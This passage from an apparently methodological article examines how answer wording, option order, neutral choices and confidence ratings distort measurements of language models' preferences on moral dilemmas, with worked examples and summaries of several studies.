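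The first design crosses polarity with answer order, so each dilemma appears with "approve" and with "oppose", and each wording is paired with both "yes or no" and "no or yes" in the instruction. The bias is the word effect plus the position effect when "yes" comes first, and the word effect minus the position effect when "no" comes first. The word effect is therefore the average of the two biases, and the position effect is half their difference.

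With reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, answering "yes" only about 5% of the time even though every question was paired with its opposite. Of that bias, −0.70 comes from the word itself and −0.21 from its position, which implies a bias of about −0.48 when "no" comes first.

The word effect still includes any tendency to favour or avoid an affirmative verdict, since "yes" is always the affirmative answer. Huang's second design replaces the words with the letters "A" and "B". It varies which letter means yes, which option comes first, and whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", giving eight versions of each dilemma. A model that treats approving and opposing as opposites should give the affirmative answer in exactly half of them, and any excess is the verdict effect.

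The table shows four of the ten models. Negative figures in the first three columns indicate a pull towards "no" or towards whichever answer comes second. Because of rounding, the word and position effects don't always add up exactly.

| Model and reasoning setting | Bias, "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict effect with A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
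| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
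| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna show nearly opposite patterns. A researcher who only reversed the question would find a problem with Sonnet 4.5 but not with Luna. Yet with neutral letters and no reasoning, Luna gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, often both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. Replacing A and B with other pairs of labels, including numerals and the Chinese words for yes and no, left the effect between +0.16 and +0.42 across Luna's three reasoning settings. Sonnet 4.5's figures should be read with more caution because fewer than half of its matched sets of yes/no questions produced a readable answer in every version, and its A/B result rests on only eleven dilemmas.

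Several configurations lean slightly towards "yes", so the bias towards "no" found earlier is not a general trait of language models, and no single correction would suit them all. Huang did not ask people the crossed questions, so there are no human figures to compare with the separate effects.

### When the question changes more than one word

Luna's large verdict effect depends on how the question is reversed. In the main experiment, the two versions differ by one word, "approve" or "oppose". Huang repeated all the forced-choice questions on three configurations, this time reversing each question with a full rewrite, which is closer to what Cheung and colleagues did. For the office dilemma, the pair might become "Should you tell the other colleague?" and "Should you keep the secret?"

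Under the rewrite, Luna's verdict effect with A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero. It was replaced by a word effect, which went from −0.03 to −0.29. The two Claude models in this test moved further in the direction they already leaned, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.74 to −0.94 and Sonnet 4.5 from −0.91 to −0.96.

One possible reason for Luna's change is that "approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites. Someone with mixed feelings might affirm both, whereas nobody can both tell a secret and keep it. The verdict effect of +0.42 describes Luna's answers to one kind of question, not a fixed property of the model. It may not occur in ordinary yes/no questions, because Huang measured it only with other labels.

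### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, and Claude Opus 5's shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum effort. But reasoning affected some features more than others. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no yes/no bias without reasoning but developed one at low effort. Luna's yes/no bias barely changed while its verdict effect halved, an improvement that would not have been detected by asking the usual reversed question.

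The reasoning setting also does not reliably show how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven of them. If a study reports only "reasoning on", the answers it describes may therefore have involved no reasoning.

### Bias is largest near indifference

The averages hide a regular pattern across dilemmas. When a model leans strongly towards one option, it gives nearly the same answer in every version. When it is close to indifferent, the versions split apart, usually in the same direction. Huang described this with a curve for each half of the flip pair:

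p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s)).

Here θ is the model's lean on the dilemma, which Huang estimated from separate rating questions. The pull of the word or position is m, measured in the same units as θ, and s describes how sharply choices respond to the lean. A small s means the model is decisive.

In the office dilemma, the odds of TELL are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. The formula reproduces both if the model's lean alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and first place multiplies those odds by 3 while second place divides them by 3. The same pull produces a smaller bias when the lean is stronger. With no lean, the model chooses TELL 75% of the time in first place and 25% in second, a bias of 0.50. With a lean of 27 to 1, the rates are about 99% and 90%, a bias of 0.09.

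Huang measured the lean separately from the yes/no answers. Calculating it from those answers would have produced some of this pattern automatically, because a strong stance leaves little room for bias. Similarly, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of economic choices, position mattered mostly when the two options were close in value.

A small average bias can therefore mean that word and position have little effect on the model, or that the dilemmas were too easy to show an effect. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no average bias, but only three of its dilemmas were near indifference, and in the fit its result comes from large word and position effects in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is a better candidate for a robust model, since 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close and its answers still barely moved. However, this applies only to the word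 and position effects, as the same configuration had a verdict effect of +0.22.

Huang also used the fit to predict how Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted effects were −0.44 for word and −0.37 for position, close to the observed −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of .20 and .39. For position, reusing the old average would have done better. The two numbers seem useful for describing a model over a set of dilemmas, but much less useful for correcting any one answer.

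### What order-balancing removes

Order-balancing means asking each question with the options in both orders, so that neither option benefits overall from coming first. If the bias towards the first option is equally strong in both orders, the model will still choose the option it prefers more than half the time, but the size of that option's lead is less reliable.

In the office dilemma, the model's lean of 3 to 1 would produce a choice rate of 75% without any pull, but the order-balanced rate is 70%. A second model with the same lean and a much stronger pull, one that multiplied or divided the odds by 27, would choose TELL about 99% of the time when it was listed first and 10% when it was listed second, giving an order-balanced rate of 54%. The first model would appear to favour honesty clearly and the second hardly at all, even though both have the same lean. A fitted scale would have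 the same problem, because it turns choice rates into distances.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, well below its rate for other models' descriptions. But position decided 72% of the choices that involved its own descriptions and only 26% of the others. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it picked its own text 83% of the time, and the gap between this rate and its rate for other models' text nearly disappeared. However, excluding the remaining items leaves out the close calls and makes the model look more decided than it is.

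Averages can also look stable while individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) includes a test with three options, one of which was "unknown". Using a single fixed order would have changed the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but the answers to 7.8% of questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the option order changed. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), which uses cultural dilemmas with ten options each, position had a negligible effect on which culture's answer the models chose. That result combines 17 models, however, so opposite position effects in different models could have cancelled out.

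Some distortions don't depend on option order. Cheung and colleagues found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. 404 Media reported that the models chose to help others about half the time when helping required a change of course, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both cases. In the office dilemma, telling is an action and keeping the secret is not, so a model might choose KEEP out of a preference for doing nothing. Swapping A and B would not reveal this, so a researcher would need a second version in which keeping the secret requires action, such as one where an email revealing it will go out tonight unless you cancel it.

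The language of the prompt also affects answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test that gave eight models 18 dilemmas, each in the dilemma's original language and in English. Choice rates differed between the two versions by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model's preferred option changed in two to six of the dilemmas. Comparisons between models may depend less on language than the rates do, since models ranked in a fairly similar order across languages in *GYROval*.

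A researcher also cannot measure a bias once and keep subtracting the same value, because the bias can change. When Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August, a measure of its position bias had fallen by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model name had not changed. Its yes/no bias was still −0.27. The comparison was small, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Does an order-dependent answer show indifference?

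Mazeika and colleagues treated order-dependent answers as a sign of indifference. Huang's data partly supports this, since models change their answers with the order mostly when the options are close. But a model can still prefer one of two close options. A decisive model will give the same letter in both orders whenever that preference is weaker than its bias toward a letter or position, so a strong bias makes a wide range of real preferences look like ties.

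GPT-4o should value the car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, but not necessarily at $3,000, the sum at which it always answered A. Raising the money in small steps would narrow the range. Suppose the model switches to the money at $2,000 when the money is option A and at $8,000 when it is option B. The point of indifference is halfway, at $5,000, if every extra dollar adds the same appeal, or $4,000 if every doubling does. In either case, the model would mildly prefer the car to $3,000, but its habit of choosing A hides that preference.

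Indifference also can't explain why some models are much more biased than others. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were close to indifferent on nearly all of Huang's dilemmas, yet the word effect was −0.70 in one and almost zero in the other. In Sonnet 4.5, the label effect was about 0.60 when the answers were "I do" and "I do not" and 0.23 when they were "1" and "2", although the first figure comes from half as many dilemmas. It is hard to see why the wording of the labels would matter this much if the model were only breaking ties. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, they committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies, although the prompt told them to decide.

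A model may still be indifferent in a particular case. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* does not settle whether a Claude Opus model was indifferent when its choices on questions of taste were almost evenly split. Without separate figures for each order, the split could mean either that the model was indifferent or that it always chose the option in the same position.

Answers that go against a model's usual bias are more informative. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), models tended to be more accurate when they chose the position they normally avoided, probably because only a clear difference between the options could overcome the bias. By the same logic, if a model usually picks the first option, choosing TELL when it is listed second is stronger evidence that the model favours telling than choosing TELL when it is listed first.

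## Offering "equal", "it depends" and other ways not to choose

A model that chooses TELL half the times it is asked the office dilemma may be indifferent, and the obvious way to check is to let it answer "equal". An expanded choice adds one or more such answers to the two options. But a model can have several reasons for taking neither option, and a single extra answer often has to cover all of them.

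### Four reasons not to pick

| Reason | In the office dilemma | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Telling and keeping the secret are equally good | Any noticeable improvement to either option |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, but they are not equal either | Only a large improvement, if anything |
| Missing facts | It depends on how much the colleague would lose | Stating the amount |
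| Unwillingness | The model declines to take sides | A different subject or different instructions |

Indifference and incomparability are the easiest to confuse. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a paper on the French university admissions platform, treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of it. An applicant who ranks two courses as equal has told the system more than one who leaves them unranked, and the two lists can lead to different results. Philosophers often use incomparability in a stronger sense, in which even someone who knows every relevant fact might find that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. This could happen when one option favours honesty and the other loyalty, because the two values have no common measure.

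### The small-improvement test

Philosophers separate the two cases by improving one option slightly. Suppose the model calls the options equal when telling would save the colleague $5,000, and the saving is then raised to $5,100. If the options were equal, TELL should now win, because it is better than something that was exactly as good as KEEP. If the model still favors neither, the options were not equal.

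The test needs a direct comparison between the two versions of TELL to check that the model prefers the improved one. Suppose it chooses the $5,100 version 97% of the time. If the original TELL and KEEP were tied on a Bradley-Terry scale, the improved TELL should also beat KEEP 97% of the time. A choice rate that stays near 50% is therefore evidence against a tie, and researchers can get this evidence even with forced choices.

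This result is weaker evidence for incomparability. The two versions of TELL differ by one number and are easy to compare, while TELL and KEEP differ in almost everything, so the model may weigh the promise differently each time. It may also be inconsistent, as the models Ajayi and colleagues tested often were. Testing a series of improvements is more informative than testing one. If the model still won't choose at $6,000 but reliably picks TELL at $50,000, the researcher has at least measured how wide the undecided range is.

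Models are also unreliable at identifying comparisons that have no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of other agents' preferences and asked questions that the lists either settled or left open. Accuracy was much lower on the open questions, and close to zero in several settings. When the lists ranked single items but the question was about bundles, all four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of twenty others. Their answers seldom marked this as an assumption.

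Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped most, but it also introduced errors. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at identifying those that the lists left undecided, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose the new answer even when the lists gave enough information to decide. The same two errors could occur with questions about a model's own values, which have no answer key. Some models could choose based on an unstated assumption, and others could answer "it depends" by default.

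### Twenty-four models with a way out

Mahajan and colleagues compared forced and expanded choice in 24 models. Their 16 values, which include truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, come from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. The researchers asked 1,200 abstract questions about which of two values should generally take priority when the two conflict, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings. They also asked 3,000 contextual questions. These were dilemmas, many of which cast the model as an AI system at work, such as one monitoring a clinical trial.

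On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ("equal" or "it depends / cannot decide") ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. In the dilemmas, models differed more by family. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still made a choice, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time.

The researchers dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values by the remaining ones, and calculated the rank correlation between the abstract and contextual rankings.

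| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the middle design, more capable models also tended to show more agreement, with a rank correlation of .58 across the 16 models that had a capability score. The other two designs showed no such relation.

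Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the neutral answers filter out weak or undecided comparisons, leaving an abstract ranking that better reflects the priorities a model acts on in dilemmas. But when they put each model's abstract ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas, agreement rarely improved, and it fell consistently in the Claude models. This result fits their conclusion poorly, because a model should find it easy to follow priorities that already guide it, although a list of 16 ranked values may just be a clumsy instruction.

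### What the dropped answers leave behind

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 could also occur because models choose only in lopsided cases, such as protection over creativity, where almost any method might show the same preference. The two rankings would then agree, but we would learn little from either about the harder comparisons.

Dropping "equal" answers can also distort the ranking. Suppose care ranks eighth of the 16 values, and the model answers "equal" whenever care meets one of the seven values above it but chooses care over each of the eight below. Care then wins 100% of its remaining comparisons and ties with the top value. Dropping answers can also leave few per value. Each value appears in 150 abstract questions, which leaves about 78 usable answers per value for a model that is neutral 48.2% of the time, 15 for one that is neutral 90% of the time, and one or two at 99%. Mahajan and colleagues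 excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time from the correlations.

They attribute the collapse in the third design to this scarcity, a plausible explanation for the Mistral models. But if neutral answers were only noise, removing them from the dilemmas should have helped wherever enough choices remained. The Llama models kept choosing, so they are the best test of the explanation.

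A direct check would be to look at what a model chose under forced choice on the pairs where it had been neutral. If those choices predict its behaviour in the dilemmas no better than chance, little was lost by dropping them. If they predict it well, the model had real preferences that its neutral answers didn't show. Mahajan and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run this check.

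Forced answers on such pairs are not always random. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, the comparison behind the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without it, GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of the countries. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to the format. That seems right about what GPT-4o would answer when not forced to choose, but the format can't explain why some countries ranked above others. The ranking may come from associations in the training data that the model would not endorse, and "no preference" may be a trained response to a sensitive question.

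Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, studied the same problem in tests of social bias. They had models choose between two options that differed by gender, such as two candidates for a teaching job, with no other information. The researchers then added "Prefer not to answer" and conclude that it made little difference to the skew when models still chose one of the two options.

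Their figures are more mixed than that. Across ten models and five sets of questions, the skew changed by at least five percentage points in 23 of 50 cases. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, it fell by at least five points in nine of the ten models, but models declined 80.5% to 99.7% of the time, so some of those figures rest on very few choices. On RedditBias, where models declined less often, the skew rose by at least five points in four models and fell by that much in none. If the dropped answers were always the close calls, the skew should have risen everywhere. Researchers therefore can't assume that neutral answers filter out the same kind of comparison on every subject.

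Neither study varied the position of the neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues always printed "equal" third and "depends" fourth, and Marcuzzi and colleagues always put "Prefer not to answer" last. A model that tends to pick the last option would look undecided in both, so order-balancing should cover the neutral answers as well.

### Scoring "equal" as a tie

Researchers don't have to discard "equal" answers. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson published an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties a probability of their own. With strengths π_i and π_j, and a number ν that sets how common ties are,

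P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j)).

If ν is 2, two equally strong options tie half the time and win a quarter of the time each. If one is nine times as strong as the other, the denominator is 9 + 1 + 6 = 16, so the stronger wins 56% of the time, the weaker wins 6%, and they tie in the remaining 38%. Ties are most common between equally strong options and become rarer as the gap grows, as they should if a tie means the chooser is indifferent.

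The ratio of wins is still π_i to π_j for any ν. If the model is right, dropping the ties and fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry scale gives the same strengths on average, but less precisely. This favors fitting a scale over using raw win rates, which would still score care as high as the top value in the example above. Keeping the ties is better, because a high rate of "equal" answers is evidence that two values are close.

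Refusals violate the central assumption of Davidson's model. A language model may decline to compare two groups of people because of the subject, however lopsided its forced choices would be. Suppose it declines 90 times in 100, chooses the first option nine times and chooses the second once. Davidson's method counts each tie as half a win for each side, so scoring the refusals as ties gives the first option 54 points and the second 46. If other pairs have already fixed ν at 2, the estimated odds shrink from 9 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. The scale would then show near-indifference, although the evidence is only ten choices and 90 refusals.

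"It depends" fits the formula no better. If the answer reflects a missing fact, it need not become rarer as one option improves, and if it reflects incomparability, it should persist after small improvements. Researchers who want to use the tie model therefore need to offer "equal" separately from "it depends" and from declining to answer. Mahajan and colleagues' abstract questions include a fourth answer, "it depends / cannot decide", which covers at least two of these.

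### Adding a better option

Someone who rejects both TELL and KEEP may have a third option in mind. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to each of 307 dilemmas. About half the dilemmas came from film plots and half from the collection that Mahajan and colleagues used. A compromise partly serves the purpose of each original option. In the office dilemma, it might be to warn the colleague of a risk without revealing the secret. A reframed option changes the problem, for instance by asking the firm to require disclosure of such risks. Fifteen models and human participants chose among all four options, presented in shuffled order.

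The compromise was the most popular choice among people and in most of the models. For the models, however, the totals depended heavily on who wrote the new options. People chose one of the two additions 60.4% of the time when humans had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The models did so 41.0% of the time on average with the human-written additions and 82.0% with GPT-5's. Picking at random among the four options would give 50%, so the models chose the human-written additions less often than chance and GPT-5's far more often. The gap was nearly as large for models from other companies as for GPT-5 itself.

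The human and GPT-5 additions belong to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. The stable human figures make this less likely to explain all of it. Models may prefer the way GPT-5 writes, or respond more than people do to a clearly worded trade-off.

The instructions also mattered. Choi and colleagues had asked models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favours a compromise almost by definition. With a neutral instruction, all 12 models they retested chose the additions less often, by 1 to 13 percentage points, and the number of models that chose them less than half the time rose from two to eight.

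The new options also changed which values the models appeared to favour. A separate model labelled each option with the values it served. In the film dilemmas, wisdom's share of the chosen values rose by 5.2 to 8.6 percentage points in the seven models with published figures, and by 5.8 among people. Freedom's share fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points in the models but by only 0.8 among people. Wisdom was defined as sound judgment and careful consideration of consequences, a description that fits many compromises. A value profile built from four options therefore partly reflects the content of the added options.

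Dropping the compromise answers does not recover the forced-choice result either. Suppose a model chooses TELL 60% of the time and KEEP 40%. A vague warning, added as a third option, might draw mostly from TELL because it also protects the colleague, leaving TELL with 20%, KEEP with 35% and the warning with 45%. If the warnings are then dropped, KEEP leads with 64%. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to three or more options rules out this reversal, because it assumes that a new option leaves the ratio between the old options' probabilities unchanged. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that the models it tested violate that assumption.

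In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, models could favour themselves, favour others or choose a balanced course, and every model chose balance every time. The researchers then removed the balanced option and asked questions such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The models' answers now differed, but only in which extreme they would accept, and the models may well have preferred the balanced option.

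### What people do with the option not to choose

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer respondents a way not to choose. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in 1979 that many people who would otherwise pick a side say "don't know" when the question offers it. They explained part of the effect by saying that respondents generally "play by the rules of the game" (from their later book, quoted in Krosnick's 2002 *The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys*). People choose among the answers on offer, so a question without "don't know" may suggest that they ought to have an opinion.

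Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and offering the option did not improve the quality of the remaining answers. They concluded that it lets people who have an opinion skip the work of forming an answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. Many polling organisations now leave the option out.

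Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, retested this online with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. When "don't know" was offered, 15% of answers were non-answers. Without it, people could still skip a question but did so only 10 times in 19,240. One participant, who was asked about the estate tax again without the option, wrote that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

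Offering "don't know" usually moved the balance of opinion among those who took a side by no more than three points, but it moved much further among people who knew little about politics. On the estate tax, this group split almost evenly when they had to choose. When "don't know" was available, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Many of the forced answers were apparently guesses, so Krosnick's advice against offering "don't know" seems sound for familiar issues but risky for obscure ones.

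In consumer research, people also avoid choosing for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found in seven studies that people put off choosing when no product had a decisive advantage, and did so more when the products looked closer in attractiveness. Simonson, in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that a brand gains share when it becomes the compromise between more extreme ones, perhaps because a middle choice is easier to justify. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option can affect how people decide even when nobody selects it. If so, a forced choice and a choice with a neutral option may be different tasks, and no way of handling the neutral answers will make the two equivalent.

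### Which explanations carry over to models

The idea that respondents follow the rules of the game, choosing among the options they are given, carries over best from human surveys to chat models, which are trained to follow instructions. When the answer options changed, GPT-4o switched from ranking countries to complete neutrality, a more extreme shift than any in the human surveys.

Of the explanations for why people give neutral answers, saving effort applies least well to language models. A model answering with one letter does about the same amount of computation whether the letter means TELL or "it depends". A model that reasons first could save computation by settling on "it depends" early, and researchers could test this by comparing the length of its reasoning before neutral and committed answers. Training offers a simpler explanation, since a model rewarded for caution would give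 neutral answers even if they saved no effort.

Models' reluctance to give an unacceptable answer closely parallels people's. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Berinsky in which "don't know" let people avoid voicing unpopular views on racial integration. In the bias tests, models declined far more often on some subjects than on others. No model declined more than 19.6% of the time on StereoSet, which asked them to compare a stereotypical statement with its opposite, but every model declined at least 80.5% of the time on BBQ. Both tests left out the information needed to choose, so missing information can't explain the difference. The wording of the questions may explain some of it, but a learned tendency to decline risky questions probably explains more.

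Dhar's explanation, that people avoid close calls, is plausible for models but has hardly been tested. Huang's separate measure of how strongly a model leans toward one side of each dilemma would allow a good test. If closeness is the cause, neutral answers should cluster where the lean is near zero. The evidence on compromises is also incomplete. In Simonson's effect, an option gains only because it is in the middle, whereas Choi and colleagues added options written to be better than the originals. To test for Simonson's effect in a model, a researcher would keep the vague warning fixed and change the options on either side of it.

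## What rating scales and stated confidence measure

A neutral answer shows that a model did not choose, but not how close it came to choosing. When a model answers the office dilemma with a rating, such as "A, 65", the 65 can stand for at least five different things, and the wording of the question determines which one. The number is not necessarily a measure of how close the decision was.

### Five meanings of one number

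| Quantity | A question that asks for it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | How much better is telling than keeping the secret, from 0 (no better) to 100 (enormously better)? | 20 |
| Certainty about one's preference | How sure are you that you prefer telling? | 90 |
| Belief that an answer is correct | How likely is it that telling is the right thing to do? | 65 |
| Forecast of one's own behaviour | If you faced this choice 100 times, how often would you tell? | 95 |
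| Acceptability of an option rated alone | How acceptable is it to tell? | 70 |

One respondent could give all five answers without contradiction. It would prefer telling only slightly but have little doubt about that preference, and so would tell nearly every time. The 65 reflects the chance that the preference is morally mistaken. The 70 rates only telling, so keeping the secret might get a 60 or a 10.

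Strength and certainty are the easiest to confuse. A researcher can check which one a rating measures by raising the stakes. Suppose a model already picks TELL every time when the colleague stands to lose $5,000, and the researcher raises the loss to $500,000. A strength rating should climb, while a certainty rating that was already near 100 can barely rise.

The usual question, "how sure are you of your choice?", fits several rows of the table. It might mean whether the model really prefers telling or whether telling is really right. Some published prompts are more specific. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked "how firm you are in choosing this option", from 0 to 1. That is closest to certainty about a preference, though "firm" also suggests an unwillingness to change one's mind. Huang asked how morally acceptable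 one action was, without comparing it to the other. A high number from one of these prompts would be consistent with a low number from the other.

### Certainty inferred from repeated answers

Researchers can also infer a model's certainty from its choices, without asking for a rating. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a three-step method for this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* and applied it to 28 models.

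1. Pool the answers that mean the same thing. "A", "Option A" and "I would tell the other colleague" are different texts but the same choice, so the probability of TELL is the sum of the probabilities of every text that means TELL. Nobody can list all those texts. For ambiguous scenarios, the researchers therefore sampled ten replies to each form of the question at temperature 1 and sorted them with matching rules.
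2. Average the choice probabilities over the question forms. Scherrer and colleagues gave their six forms equal weight. They note that this is a decision for the analyst, because nobody knows how often users would phrase a question each way, and other weights can give other results.
3. Compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options.

With p_k as the probability of option k, the entropy in bits is

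H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

For two options it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same choice, to 1, when it splits evenly. Take the model that picks TELL 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Its average choice rate is 70%, so

H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the order of the options. The entropy is 0.47 bits when TELL is first and 1 bit when it is second, an average of 0.73. The remaining 0.15 bits come from the disagreement between the two orders. A model that always picks the first option has an entropy of 0 within each order and 1 bit overall, so all of its apparent uncertainty comes from the order of the options.

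On scenarios with an obvious right answer, six of the smallest models looked uncertain, for two different reasons. The three from OpenAI were fairly certain within each question form, but their answers differed between forms. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain in every form. On ambiguous scenarios most models were uncertain, but seven, nearly all commercial, were more certain, with an average entropy of about 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of roughly 80 to 20.

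Like the choice rate, entropy depends on the sampling temperature. If a model's answers to one question form have an entropy of 0.88 bits at temperature 1, they would have 0.62 bits at temperature 0.5 and 0.97 bits at temperature 2. Small samples can also make models look too certain. A model that picks TELL 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of giving ten identical answers in ten samples, which would make its estimated entropy zero. Refusals can make models look too uncertain, because Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50–50 split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a question form.

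Reading token probabilities directly avoids the sampling problem, but the probabilities can still vary between runs. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o the same question about two business plans 100 times. The probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, corresponding to entropies of 0.90 and 0.40 bits. They attribute the variation to hardware and rounding.

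Entropy is no better than the choice rate at showing how strong a preference is, and it can't show whether the model would describe itself as sure.

### Why preferences have no calibration test

For factual questions, researchers can check stated confidence against the truth. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 10 points.

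The office dilemma has no answer key, so if a model picks TELL with a confidence of 80, nothing in the dilemma shows whether 80 is too high or too low. A researcher could use a panel's majority view as the key, but this would measure how well the model predicts the panel. Even if moral questions have correct answers, the researcher would need a way to find them that does not rely on the judgement being tested.

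Researchers can check whether a model's forecast of its own choices is correct. If the model predicts that it will pick TELL in 95 of 100 trials, they can run 100 trials and count. The other quantities can't be checked this way, so researchers need a substitute for correctness.

| Substitute | What the researcher compares with the rating | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on re-asking | How often the model repeats its choice | A model that always picks the first option repeats itself perfectly |
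| Agreement across formats | Whether the model favours the same option when it answers in another form | The same bias may affect both formats |
| Resistance to pressure | Whether the model keeps its choice when someone objects | A model may be stubborn about everything |
| Match with behaviour | Whether the model acts as its answer suggests | A general idea of how chatbots behave may be enough to produce a match |

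When a model changes its answer after being told that experts disagree with it, the reason is also ambiguous. The model may have been unsure, or it may have been sure and then treated the experts' view as new evidence.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

A rating can track something only if it varies, and models often use a small part of the scale. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave a small Meta model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which one person can be sacrificed to save five. Some versions changed how to divert the trolley and others changed who was on the tracks. The researchers coded one reply to each version, and every reply included a confidence rating out of 10. Eighteen ratings were 8, nine were 9, and none was below 6.

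Eleven of the replies set out the arguments but made no recommendation, leaving the decision to the reader's values. They still included confidence ratings of 6 to 8. In one, the model said it was "not entirely confident in either option" and gave a confidence of 7. It isn't clear what these ratings measure. The model may have been rating its confidence in its summary of the arguments, or it may have supplied a number only because the prompt required one.

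Ratings were higher on average when the model made a choice. The 20 replies that chose averaged 8.5, compared with 7.4 for those that didn't, and every rating of 9 came from a reply that recommended an action. But a researcher who collected only the ratings would find the model confident throughout and miss that it declined to choose in more than a third of the cases. The exact averages mean little because they come from one small model and one reply per prompt.

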